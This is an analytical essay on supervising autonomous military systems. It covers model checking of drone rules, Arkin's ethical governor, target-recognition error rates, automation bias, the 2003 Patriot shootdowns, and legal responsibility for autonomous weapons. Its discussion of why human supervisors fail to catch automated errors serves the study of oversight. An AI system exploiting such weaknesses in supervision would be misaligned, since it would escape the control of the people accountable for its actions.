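The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a tool that lets drone operators use model checking without learning formal logic. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes how an operator builds a rule from ready-made English phrases and places on a map. A typical pattern requires an event, such as a drone visiting a bridge, to happen at least once every set number of minutes. Software translates the rule into logic and checks it against the flight plans the operator has drawn up.

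Six people tried the tool while planning for three drones to escort a convoy. Their comments were generally positive, but they found some of the wording difficult and wanted more feedback from the checker. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the checker explain where and how a plan broke a rule. They also called for experiments to test whether model checking improves mission planning, which their trial had not measured.

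In the checker's model, a drone turns instantly. The checker would therefore pass a plan in which the small aircraft described earlier flies to a waypoint 50 metres inside the boundary and turns back. A real aircraft that began its turn at the waypoint would cross the boundary by about 21 metres.

The proof behind the F-16 system has similar conditions. It shows that the aircraft will never leave the safe region if it starts there and moves as the equations predict, and if the backup manoeuvre works as modelled. The software also needs accurate measurements of the aircraft's position and motion. The equations represent the aircraft as a single point and leave out wind.

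Even in the successful tests, the aircraft did not match the equations exactly. According to the equations, limiting the commanded g-force guaranteed that the measured g-force would stay within the limit too. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured g-force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, though it stayed far below what the pilot had asked for. The researchers attribute the overshoot to delays in the aircraft's controls.

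Wind could cause a much larger error for a slow drone. Suppose the small aircraft has a tailwind of 10 metres per second as it approaches the boundary. It will keep drifting outwards until it has turned through 120 degrees, which takes about 7.4 seconds. The distance it needs is then

71 × sin 120° + 10 × 7.4 ≈ 61 + 74 = 135 metres.

A proof that assumes still air would accept a turn that began 71 metres from the line, but the aircraft would end up 64 metres outside it. Faulty position data would be worse. If jamming shifted the reported position by 200 metres, the software could fly the aircraft well into a restricted area without recording a violation.

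Engineers can include such errors in the model and prove that the rule holds, for example, for every wind up to 15 metres per second and every position error up to 20 metres. This requires a wider margin, which may leave little usable space in a small area. A commander who receives a proof should also receive these limits, and the controller needs instructions for when the wind or the position error exceeds them.

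### Rules that depend on recognising something

A rule against attacking civilian lorries is easy to code, but to apply it the software can rely only on the label that its sensors and recognition program have given each vehicle.

Suppose 1,000 lorries use a road in one day and 20 of them are military. The software recognises 95% of the military lorries and mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military. It will label 19 military lorries and 49 civilian lorries as military, so 72% of the lorries with that label will be civilian. An engineer could still prove that the software never fires at a lorry it has labelled civilian, but this would not protect the drivers of the 49 civilian lorries labelled military.

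Requiring a second, different kind of sensor to agree would help a lot. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the software would label about 18 military lorries and two or three civilian ones as military, and the civilian share would fall to about 12%. But the mistakes may well have a common cause, since both a camera and a radar could mistake a civilian lorry for an army lorry of the same make.

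These figures also depend on the traffic. The same software would do much better on a road that only the enemy's army used, so a test result from one place is a poor guide to performance in another. The problem also affects aircraft and older software, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to encode the laws of war is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed in the late 2000s. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works roughly as follows:

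1. It collects the available evidence about the target and its surroundings.
2. It checks the proposed attack against prohibitions that programmers have derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders require an attack on this target. If none does, the weapon stays silent.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected civilian harm acceptable, given the target's military importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

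Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulator. One scenario drew on a 2006 decision by US forces in Afghanistan not to strike a large gathering of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated aircraft found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a coded rule protected the site.

The demonstration shows that a program can apply such rules consistently once it has the facts. But the simulation supplied facts that would be hard to establish from a real aircraft, including that the people were enemy fighters. The governor also judges proportionality by assigning values to the target's importance and the civilian harm, then comparing them. The law provides no such values, so the software would enforce a programmer's choice equally well whether it allowed two expected civilian deaths in an attack on a radar or none.

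A commander can set a fixed ceiling on expected civilian harm, and software can check it like any other measurable limit. The ceiling can stop some attacks, but it can't establish that the remaining attacks are proportionate, because an attack below the ceiling would still be unlawful if the expected harm were excessive relative to a very small military advantage.

Later work has not removed these difficulties. Hughes and colleagues wanted their model checker to cover rules of engagement, but they tried it on a surveillance mission, which gave them little chance to test rules about force. The language-model advisers in CAIRN, the drone-search system from 2025, might detect legal problems that no coded rule covers, but their answers can be inconsistent. DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to develop benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult military situations are and how well autonomous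 systems could handle them. Such benchmarks would be valuable because a demonstration with a few scenarios doesn't provide an error rate.

The recent tests on real aircraft are much more convincing, but they show software enforcing boundaries and limits on altitude and g-force. They are not evidence that it can judge proportionality.

### Every check passes and the attack is unlawful

Imagine an armed ground vehicle with orders to attack enemy army lorries in a marked area between two and four o'clock. Before it fires, the software checks five conditions:

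- The vehicle and the target are both inside the area.
- The time is between two and four.
- The recognition program is at least 95% confident that the target is an enemy army lorry.
- The sensors detect no civilians within 100 metres.
- The expected civilian harm is below the commander's ceiling.

At half past two, an enemy platoon surrenders to the base by radio. An officer accepts and tells the soldiers to drive unarmed to a checkpoint in their two lorries. The road runs through the marked area. At twenty to three, the vehicle detects the first lorry, identifies it correctly with 98% confidence and finds nobody else nearby. All five conditions hold, so the vehicle fires.

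The attack is unlawful because the soldiers had surrendered and were following the officer's instructions. Better cameras would not have prevented it, since the recognition program identified the lorry correctly. A formal proof that the vehicle fires only when all five conditions hold would also still be correct. The missing fact was in a radio conversation, and the code had no way to represent it.

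A programmer could add a sixth condition to check for surrender, but it would work only if the officer remembered to enter the surrender and the update reached the vehicle in time. Other cases might need further conditions, such as a local ceasefire or captured lorries that friendly troops have started to drive.

In a safer design, the software refuses to fire if any of the five conditions is unmet, but meeting all five is never enough to justify firing. The software could then stop an attack outside the area even if an operator had ordered it, but a person with current information would still have to judge whether an attack that passed every check was lawful. The dispute over approval is about how close to the attack that judgement must be made, and in this case two o'clock would have been too early.

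### People break rules too

Arkin replies to objections of this kind that robots should be compared with people, and that soldiers under stress do not always follow the law. A robot has no fear or anger, and it need not fire first to protect itself. A US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006 supports his point about soldiers. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were more likely to do so.

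The survey shows that people need checks on their behaviour, but not that software would carry out fewer unlawful attacks. Most of this mistreatment did not involve selecting targets, and the software might make mistakes that even a frightened soldier would not.

The answer depends partly on how often the decisive fact lies outside the code. Suppose people make an unlawful decision in 5% of difficult cases. Software gets 1% of the cases wrong when the code represents all the relevant facts, and every case wrong when it doesn't. If a fraction *q* of the cases turns on a missing fact, the software does better only when

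0.01 × (1 − *q*) + *q* < 0.05, which gives *q* < 0.04, or about 4%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a test would be biased towards the software if it included only cases the programmers foresaw, and just as biased against it if it included only surrenders by radio.

A fair comparison would give the same realistic missions to trained soldiers, to software alone, and to soldiers whose attacks the software can block. The soldiers should be tired and short of time, as they would be in combat. Every group should receive the raw pictures and messages instead of correct labels. People who did not write the code should choose the cases, in proportions that match real operations as far as anyone knows them. Military lawyers could then judge each decision without knowing who or what had made it. They should count the lawful attacks that each group missed as well as the unlawful ones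 it made, because otherwise a system that never fired would get a perfect score.

The test would need about 2,300 independent decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate at the usual 5% significance level. Decisions by the same soldier, or by the same software in nearly identical scenes, are not fully independent, so the actual number would be higher.

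## Will a supervisor catch a wrong action?

A supervisor who can refuse or stop an action protects the team only if they notice a wrong action in time. They also have to distinguish wrong actions from sound ones that look strange. Stopping every unfamiliar action would lose much of the controller's benefit, because a controller that did only what the operator expected would add little except speed.

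Complacency and automation bias are related habits that make a supervisor less likely to catch a wrong action. Lange and colleagues define complacency as failing to detect that the automation has malfunctioned. Automation bias includes accepting bad recommendations and failing to act because the software has not prompted the operator. At the base, a complacent operator might stop looking at the coverage map after three quiet weeks and miss a gap that the controller has also missed. An operator with automation bias might see on camera that a road is flooded and still approve the route along it. The complacent operator needs a reason to look, whereas the biased operator has already looked and needs a reason to believe the camera over the recommendation.

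Low trust in automation does little to ensure that a supervisor will catch a wrong action. Rebensky and colleagues cite research in which people under a heavy workload used automation more, even when they did not trust it. In another study they cite, operators neglected to monitor their vehicles when unrelated work peaked.

### More automation and worse failures

Researchers compare systems by their degree of automation, which rises as software does more of the work or takes over later stages of it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. An alarm that names the problem is more automated than one that only signals trouble, and a system that also recommends a response is more automated still.

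*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) pooled 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the software worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse, apparently because they had lost track of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses seem most likely when the software selects the action as well as analysing information.

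A more recent air traffic control experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave participants software that helped detect aircraft on conflicting paths. The software sometimes failed to resolve a conflict, and the participant had to step in. People with the lower degree of automation did so faster.

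The benefit in normal conditions also appears when people work with several unmanned aircraft. Rebensky and colleagues had 41 people work with four simulated aircraft that photographed soldiers. The participants either labelled each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral themselves, received advice, confirmed the software's label, or could veto it. They identified significantly more targets correctly when they confirmed labels (p = 0.001) or could veto them (p = 0.015) than when they did the labelling themselves. The level of autonomy explained about 13% of the variation in performance. However, the score counted all correct identifications together, so it doesn't show how many came from accepting a correct label and how many from catching a wrong one.

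Researchers dispute whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and found little support for the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected to the experiment's measures and low statistical power, among other things. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make it risky to predict one from the other.

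The size of the effect for trained military operators is therefore uncertain. But an experiment with low statistical power offers little reassurance when a single missed failure can kill somebody, and trained crews did not catch the error in at least one well-documented military case.

### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air with radar and classifies them with software. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop.

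The first aircraft was a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. In the inquiry's view, they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

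The crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no response. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The Tornado had not answered because its transponder had a fault, probably a failed power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could have tried the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with the symbol.

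The crew queried the Tornado and got no reply, but this check could hardly have changed their minds, because the software had already used the same lack of reply as one of its reasons for classifying the aircraft as hostile. A supervisor who has only the software's information can catch errors in its reasoning but can't tell when it is missing facts.

The British summary says the crew had about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on the human side of the system, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure probably deserves more weight because it comes from the inquiry into this accident, though the two may measure different intervals. The inquiry also found that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew's training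 had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command also investigated and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. This is more worrying than a finding of carelessness would have been, because it means a crew could follow the procedures and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

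### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of how a US Navy F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April while flying back to its carrier from central Iraq. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command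 centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley, who led the Army's later study of both shootdowns, says instead that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track and there was no ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile near the predicted point, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

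The accounts disagree about whether anyone at the command centre meant to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command's summary did not explain how. In Central Command's version, three groups treated each other's reports as confirmation, although similar equipment may have been producing the same error. In Hawley's version, the pause that commanders had added for safety led to the launch, because the officer did not know or remember what the switch would release.

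### A rare mistake among many friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, pointed to the number of friendly flights, about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the campaign. In that time, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft. The system was extremely reliable when measured per sortie, with roughly one mistake in 20,500, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

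An operator could therefore have seen weeks of correct classifications and still faced a nearly one in five chance that the next launch would be a mistake. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It also wrote that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises.

The Army had warnings about the Patriot software too. According to Hawley, operational tests had revealed problems with classification before the war, but this information was never included in the crews' training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the operators' skills had "atrophied" during 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, which left them out of practice at tracking everything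 else in the sky.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force immediately barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley doubts that this would have worked against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for approval. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule went untested, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

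The British inquiry's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army added more oversight to the firing decision and taught trainees how to question the system's classification. It also tested a larger coordination centre at battalion level, because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone.

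The results were mixed. When the Army tested updated software in 2006, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. The Army had not made training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient.

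The problem extends beyond Patriot. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, among other causes.

### Tactics that look wrong

The Patriot crews knew what an incoming missile was supposed to look like, but supervisors of software that learns its own tactics may not know what to expect from it. Even the researchers who ran the patrol experiment struggled to explain their vehicles' movements.

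An operator who judges such a team by asking "would I have done that?" can wrongly stop an action or wrongly allow one. Lange and colleagues warn that an operator may interrupt a novel but correct move. They add that knowing about such moves can make people complacent, because almost any odd behaviour could be a clever solution. An aircraft that circles an empty field might have found a good vantage point, or it might have a corrupted map.

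One response is to train software to behave more like a person. FALCONET, the method mentioned earlier for its odd drivers, comes from a doctoral dissertation by Stein (2009), in *Falconet*. It trains a neural network in two phases:

1. *Imitation.* Human trainers carry out the task from many different starting situations. The training process scores candidate networks on how closely their decisions match the trainers' decisions.
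2. *Practice.* The networks then attempt the task themselves, and the process scores them on how well they do it.

Software trained only by imitation might act unintelligently in situations its trainers never encountered. The odd drivers came from training by practice alone, because the score didn't penalise strange behaviour. A programmer could add a rule against driving backwards, but would have to think of it first, and would then need another rule for the next quirk.

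In that simulation, software trained in both phases kept recognisably human habits and still performed at least as well as software that had only practised. Networks that had learned from different trainers even had slightly different quirks.

It is less clear that FALCONET makes errors easier to catch. Lange and colleagues thought people would probably trust humanlike behaviour more, and said this should be tested. But a supervisor also needs to recognise errors. Driving backwards is conspicuous enough to warn a supervisor, but if the software drives like a competent person, its wrong turns will look like those of someone who knows something the supervisor doesn't.

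Lange and colleagues also suggest dividing the software into layers that learn separately, such as one that classifies what the sensors detect, one that schedules patrols and one that steers. Engineers could choose which layers learn and which follow fixed rules. This would give a supervisor something more specific to check. If a boat heads for an unexpected place, the supervisor could see whether the software misidentified an object there or identified it correctly but scheduled an odd patrol.

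A supervisor could also judge an unfamiliar move by its results. For example, before an aircraft starts circling a field, the controller could display that it expects a view of the north road within three minutes. If the view does not appear, the supervisor has a reason to intervene even without understanding the tactic. This works only if the supervisor can still reverse the move after three minutes.

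### Showing the software's reasons

Several researchers hope that better displays will solve much of the problem. In lecture slides for NASA, Wickens argues that transparency can reduce the damage when highly automated systems fail, because it helps people stay aware of the situation.

The most relevant experiment is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles using software that recommended a best plan and a second choice for each mission. The display showed either the basic plan alone, the plan with the software's reasons, or the plan with its reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

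People made better choices when the display showed more information, without taking longer or having a measurably higher workload. This is good evidence that showing the software's reasons can help a supervisor who has information the software lacks. If the display shows that the software recommended a boat because it is the fastest, an operator who has just read that the commander wants to avoid being seen can tell at once that the software didn't account for stealth.

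But a supervisor who sees a wrong recommendation in three cases out of eight has good reason to stay alert. Errors in a working system should be much rarer, and the experiment does not show whether people would keep reading the reasons after 200 correct plans. Trust also rose as the display showed more. That is fine when the reasons are sound, but a convincing explanation of a bad plan could lead a supervisor to approve it. This could happen with the subtle mistakes in the Air Force's DASH experiments, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, because the rest of the plan could look sensible.

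Language models increase this danger, because a planning adviser built on one could write a fluent justification for any plan it produced. An operator who had seen only one of CAIRN's contradictory answers about the blue bicycle would have had little reason to doubt it. An adviser would be more useful if it listed the facts it relied on, with the source and age of each, because an operator can check those. For the Tornado, such a list might have consisted of a missing reply and a flight path that fitted a generic missile, and a crew trained to doubt both might have waited.

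### Ten errors in a thousand

Suppose the controller makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. Suppose also that the supervisor rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the sound ones. The supervisor then stops 8 errors and lets 2 through, but also blocks about 50 of the 990 sound actions, so only about 14% of the rejections are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common errors are and how often the supervisor objects without cause:

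| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 2 | About 50 |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 2 | About 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 5 | 5 | About 10 |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | About 50 |

In the first case, supervision is worthwhile if an error does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a sound action (49.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 6.2). If better software makes only one error in 1,000, the ratio rises to about 62. A supervisor who was useful last year may then do more harm than good on routine patrols, even while performing just as well. Supervision may still be worthwhile for attacks, because hitting the wrong lorry may do more than 62 times as much harm as blocking a sound action.

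A rejection could trigger a two-minute check instead of cancelling the action. The 50 mistaken rejections would then take 100 minutes in total to check. A patrol could easily spare that time, but if a ship were under missile attack, the missile would arrive before even one check was finished.

The example also shows why staying alert is hard. At the rate operators called plays in the IMPACT trial, 100 recommendations would take a little over four hours. The supervisor would see one error in that time, and closely checking the other 99 recommendations would have been wasted effort. Without some help, a supervisor is unlikely to keep rejecting 80% of the errors under those conditions.

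### Can a supervisor be worse than none?

Hawley concludes from more than 35 years of work on Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He writes that officials could claim a human was in control when this meant little more than having someone sitting at the console. If that person catches no wrong actions, the supervision seems to do no good but also no harm.

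Supervision can do harm because other people rely on it. Patriot's developers and testers assumed that operators would make up for its known classification problems, and no test ever confirmed this. Suppose a commander would accept unsupervised software only if it made no more than 2 errors per 1,000 recommendations, but would accept 10 with a supervisor expected to catch 80% of them. The commander expects 2 errors to get through either way. If the supervisor catches only 50%, 5 get through, and the team would have been safer with the more accurate software and no supervisor. The supervisor may also block sound actions, as in the table.

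This is a strong argument against supervision that exists only on paper, but a weaker one for removing people, because the commander in the example could demand the better software and keep the supervisor too. Patriot's record also does not show that removing the crew would have helped. If the British account is right, software that fired automatically as soon as the Tornado met its criteria would have destroyed the aircraft at least as quickly.

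People who want to keep supervisors argue that the crews of 2003 never had a fair chance, because their training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". The Defense Science Board wanted exercises with confusing scenarios and surprises, and Hawley wants crews to use hard cases to learn when to trust the system and when to double-check it. He cites aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control as places where people stay wary for years, though he thinks that few organisations manage this and that Patriot units had not.

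Training doesn't give operators more time, however, and Hawley accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation because operators who checked each missile would be overwhelmed. In such cases the useful human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses the mode and how much friendly traffic may fly nearby. A supervisor who has a minute may be able to help, but only if the display shows the doubtful facts within a few seconds and the crew are allowed to wait.

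Design matters just as much. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A better design would let the operator hold fire on one track while the system kept defending against the others. The control that releases a weapon should have no other function, so that an operator who is only preparing the system can't fire by mistake. The supervisor also needs at least one source of information that the software has not already used, such as a flight schedule, a second type of sensor or a radio call to the unit that owns the airspace.

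A commander can test whether all this works by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones in exercises and counting how many the supervisor rejects. The sample must be reasonably large, because a supervisor who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. The planted errors should also be rare and unannounced, because supervisors who expect frequent tests will check recommendations much more carefully than usual.

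## Who answers for what the team does?

When an error kills or injures someone, answering for it can mean four things. Criminal liability means a court convicts a person of a crime. State responsibility means a country has broken its international obligations and owes reparation. Discipline lets an armed force punish its own members for bad work, even if it was not criminal. Moral blame is the reproach a person deserves, whatever a court or an employer decides.

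One event can lead to some of these without the others. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook it for a building the Taliban had seized. US Central Command disciplined 16 people, and the United States made condolence payments to families. Nobody faced criminal charges, because investigators concluded that the crew had not known they were firing at a hospital.

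Software changes state responsibility the least. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, makes each side responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, so nobody has to work out which officer was at fault. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, adds that failing to take precautions in attack is not in itself an international crime, although it can make the state responsible. A country may owe compensation for a badly planned attack even if no court could convict anyone. But someone still has to show that the attack broke the law, and the state usually holds the evidence. Compensation also doesn't discipline or remove an officer who ignored a warning.

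### Command responsibility

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly liable for the order. Under command responsibility, a commander who gave no such order is still liable for failing to act if they had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, or to report them to the authorities. Courts look for signs such as the power to give orders, discipline troops and withdraw them. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the doctrine can cover autonomous weapons. They think a commander's ability to withdraw such a weapon or confine it to an area closely resembles control over soldiers. Spadaro objects that commanders make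 the same decisions about all their weapons, and nobody treats other weapons as subordinates.

The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent and knowledge, which software cannot have in the legal sense. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the prohibited act is enough, just as a commander must still stop a soldier whose mental state rules out punishment. Spadaro replies that such soldiers are rare, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Treating the human operator as the subordinate may not help, because an operator who had no idea that the software would attack civilians may have committed no crime for the commander to prevent.

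The International Criminal Court can convict military commanders who "should have known" about their forces' crimes, but this knowledge standard is also hard to apply to autonomous systems. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack the expertise to predict how such a system will behave. That lack of expertise is a poor excuse if the commander never asked for the test results. Spadaro derives a duty to understand one's weapons from the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

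A commander may also know how often the software is wrong without knowing when. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, cite reports that Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza for likely links to militant groups, had an error rate of up to 10%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one among 100 people flagged by such a system is

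1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997.

For most war crimes, the court requires intent and knowledge, which can include virtual certainty that a result will follow. A commander who attacked everyone on the list would be virtually certain to hit somebody wrongly flagged, but the chance that any one person was wrongly flagged would be only 10%. The outcome of a trial could depend on whether the judges considered the attacks together or individually.

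Prevention is the part of the doctrine that best suits software. Commanders can train operators, limit where and when a weapon works, demand reports after attacks and order changes to the software. Spadaro thinks that a first malfunction might not amount to a war crime by anyone, but it would put both operator and commander on notice. The commander might then have to withdraw the system until engineers had fixed it. Punishment suits software much less well, because a commander can switch it off but cannot discipline it or send it for trial.

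Scharf and Bazzy would have judges adapt the doctrine to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to oversee the software as they oversee troops, and any punishment would fall on people. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders. The adapted doctrine would cover people who carelessly ignored signs of a fault, but some of them have no power to stop a particular attack. Spadaro warns that extending the doctrine would make whoever was nominally in control liable without enough personal guilt.

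One of Scharf and Bazzy's cases does not clearly need the new concept of a digital subordinate. In late 2023 an AI tool estimated the location of a Hamas commander from intercepted calls. According to the press reports they cite, Israeli officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and the strike killed more than 125 civilians. If the reports are right, the officers knew about the likely harm, and a prosecutor could examine their decision under the ordinary rule of proportionality. The concept would matter more if the error had been hidden inside the software.

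### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the wording of the law. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control it well enough. If software keeps learning after it leaves the factory, both the manufacturer and the operator may be unable to do that, and then nobody is responsible for what it does.

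Robert Sparrow applied this worry to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that none of the programmer, the commander or the machine can fairly be held responsible for what the weapon does. A programmer who warned users that the weapon might choose the wrong target has passed the risk to them, and cannot control what it later learns. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires someone who can answer for each death.

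One reply is that commanders who deploy a weapon knowingly accept its risks, as they already do with artillery shells that sometimes land in the wrong place. Sparrow considered this comparison but thought it unfair once the machine really chooses its own targets. The reply seems strong when a commander knows the error rate, and even a commander who doesn't know it may be at fault for using a weapon without proper testing. The remaining cases are accidents that competent people tried to foresee but could not have. These also happen with ordinary aircraft, so the gap in responsibility is real but probably narrower than Sparrow suggests.

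Another reply is that institutions can assign responsibility beforehand. Devitt's proposed advance control directive would do this for the use of force, and the person who signs a working agreement could answer for the permissions in it. A signature can settle who must explain an accident or resign over it, but it can't by itself make that person morally to blame. For that, Devitt also requires that the person could decide freely, had the relevant knowledge and could reasonably foresee the consequences. An officer ordered to sign for unfamiliar software might meet none of these conditions.

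Governments have provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. This doesn't settle which of several people is responsible. The principle may also conflict with how people think, since a study cited by Spadaro found that staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

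### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for avoiding the gap. Neither requires a person to approve each action.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a commander keeps vehicles off a road so that villagers can walk there safely, but floods then force the villagers onto a nearby track. If the software stores only that the road is closed, it may send a vehicle down the track. The software fails the condition even though it follows the order, because it doesn't respond to the reason for the order.

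Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designed or used the system must both understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Different people can easily meet each requirement without anyone meeting both. An engineer may know exactly how the software fails but regard accidents as the army's responsibility, while an officer may accept full responsibility but know the system only from a two-page summary.

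The conditions are useful because they draw attention to design as well as operation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) similarly distinguishes direct control by an operator from indirect control through design and testing. It quotes American officials who told UN experts that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little, if any, judgement. But the tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count when the commander and the villagers want different things, and software may respond to some reasons and miss others. An inquiry would have to examine particular decisions rather than declare the whole system under control.

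### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest operator, even if that person had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, who had been misled by an indicator light. The light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

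A 2018 crash in Arizona led to a similar distribution of blame. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was clearly at fault, but the case shows how a distracted operator can be the only person convicted when the design also contributed to a death.

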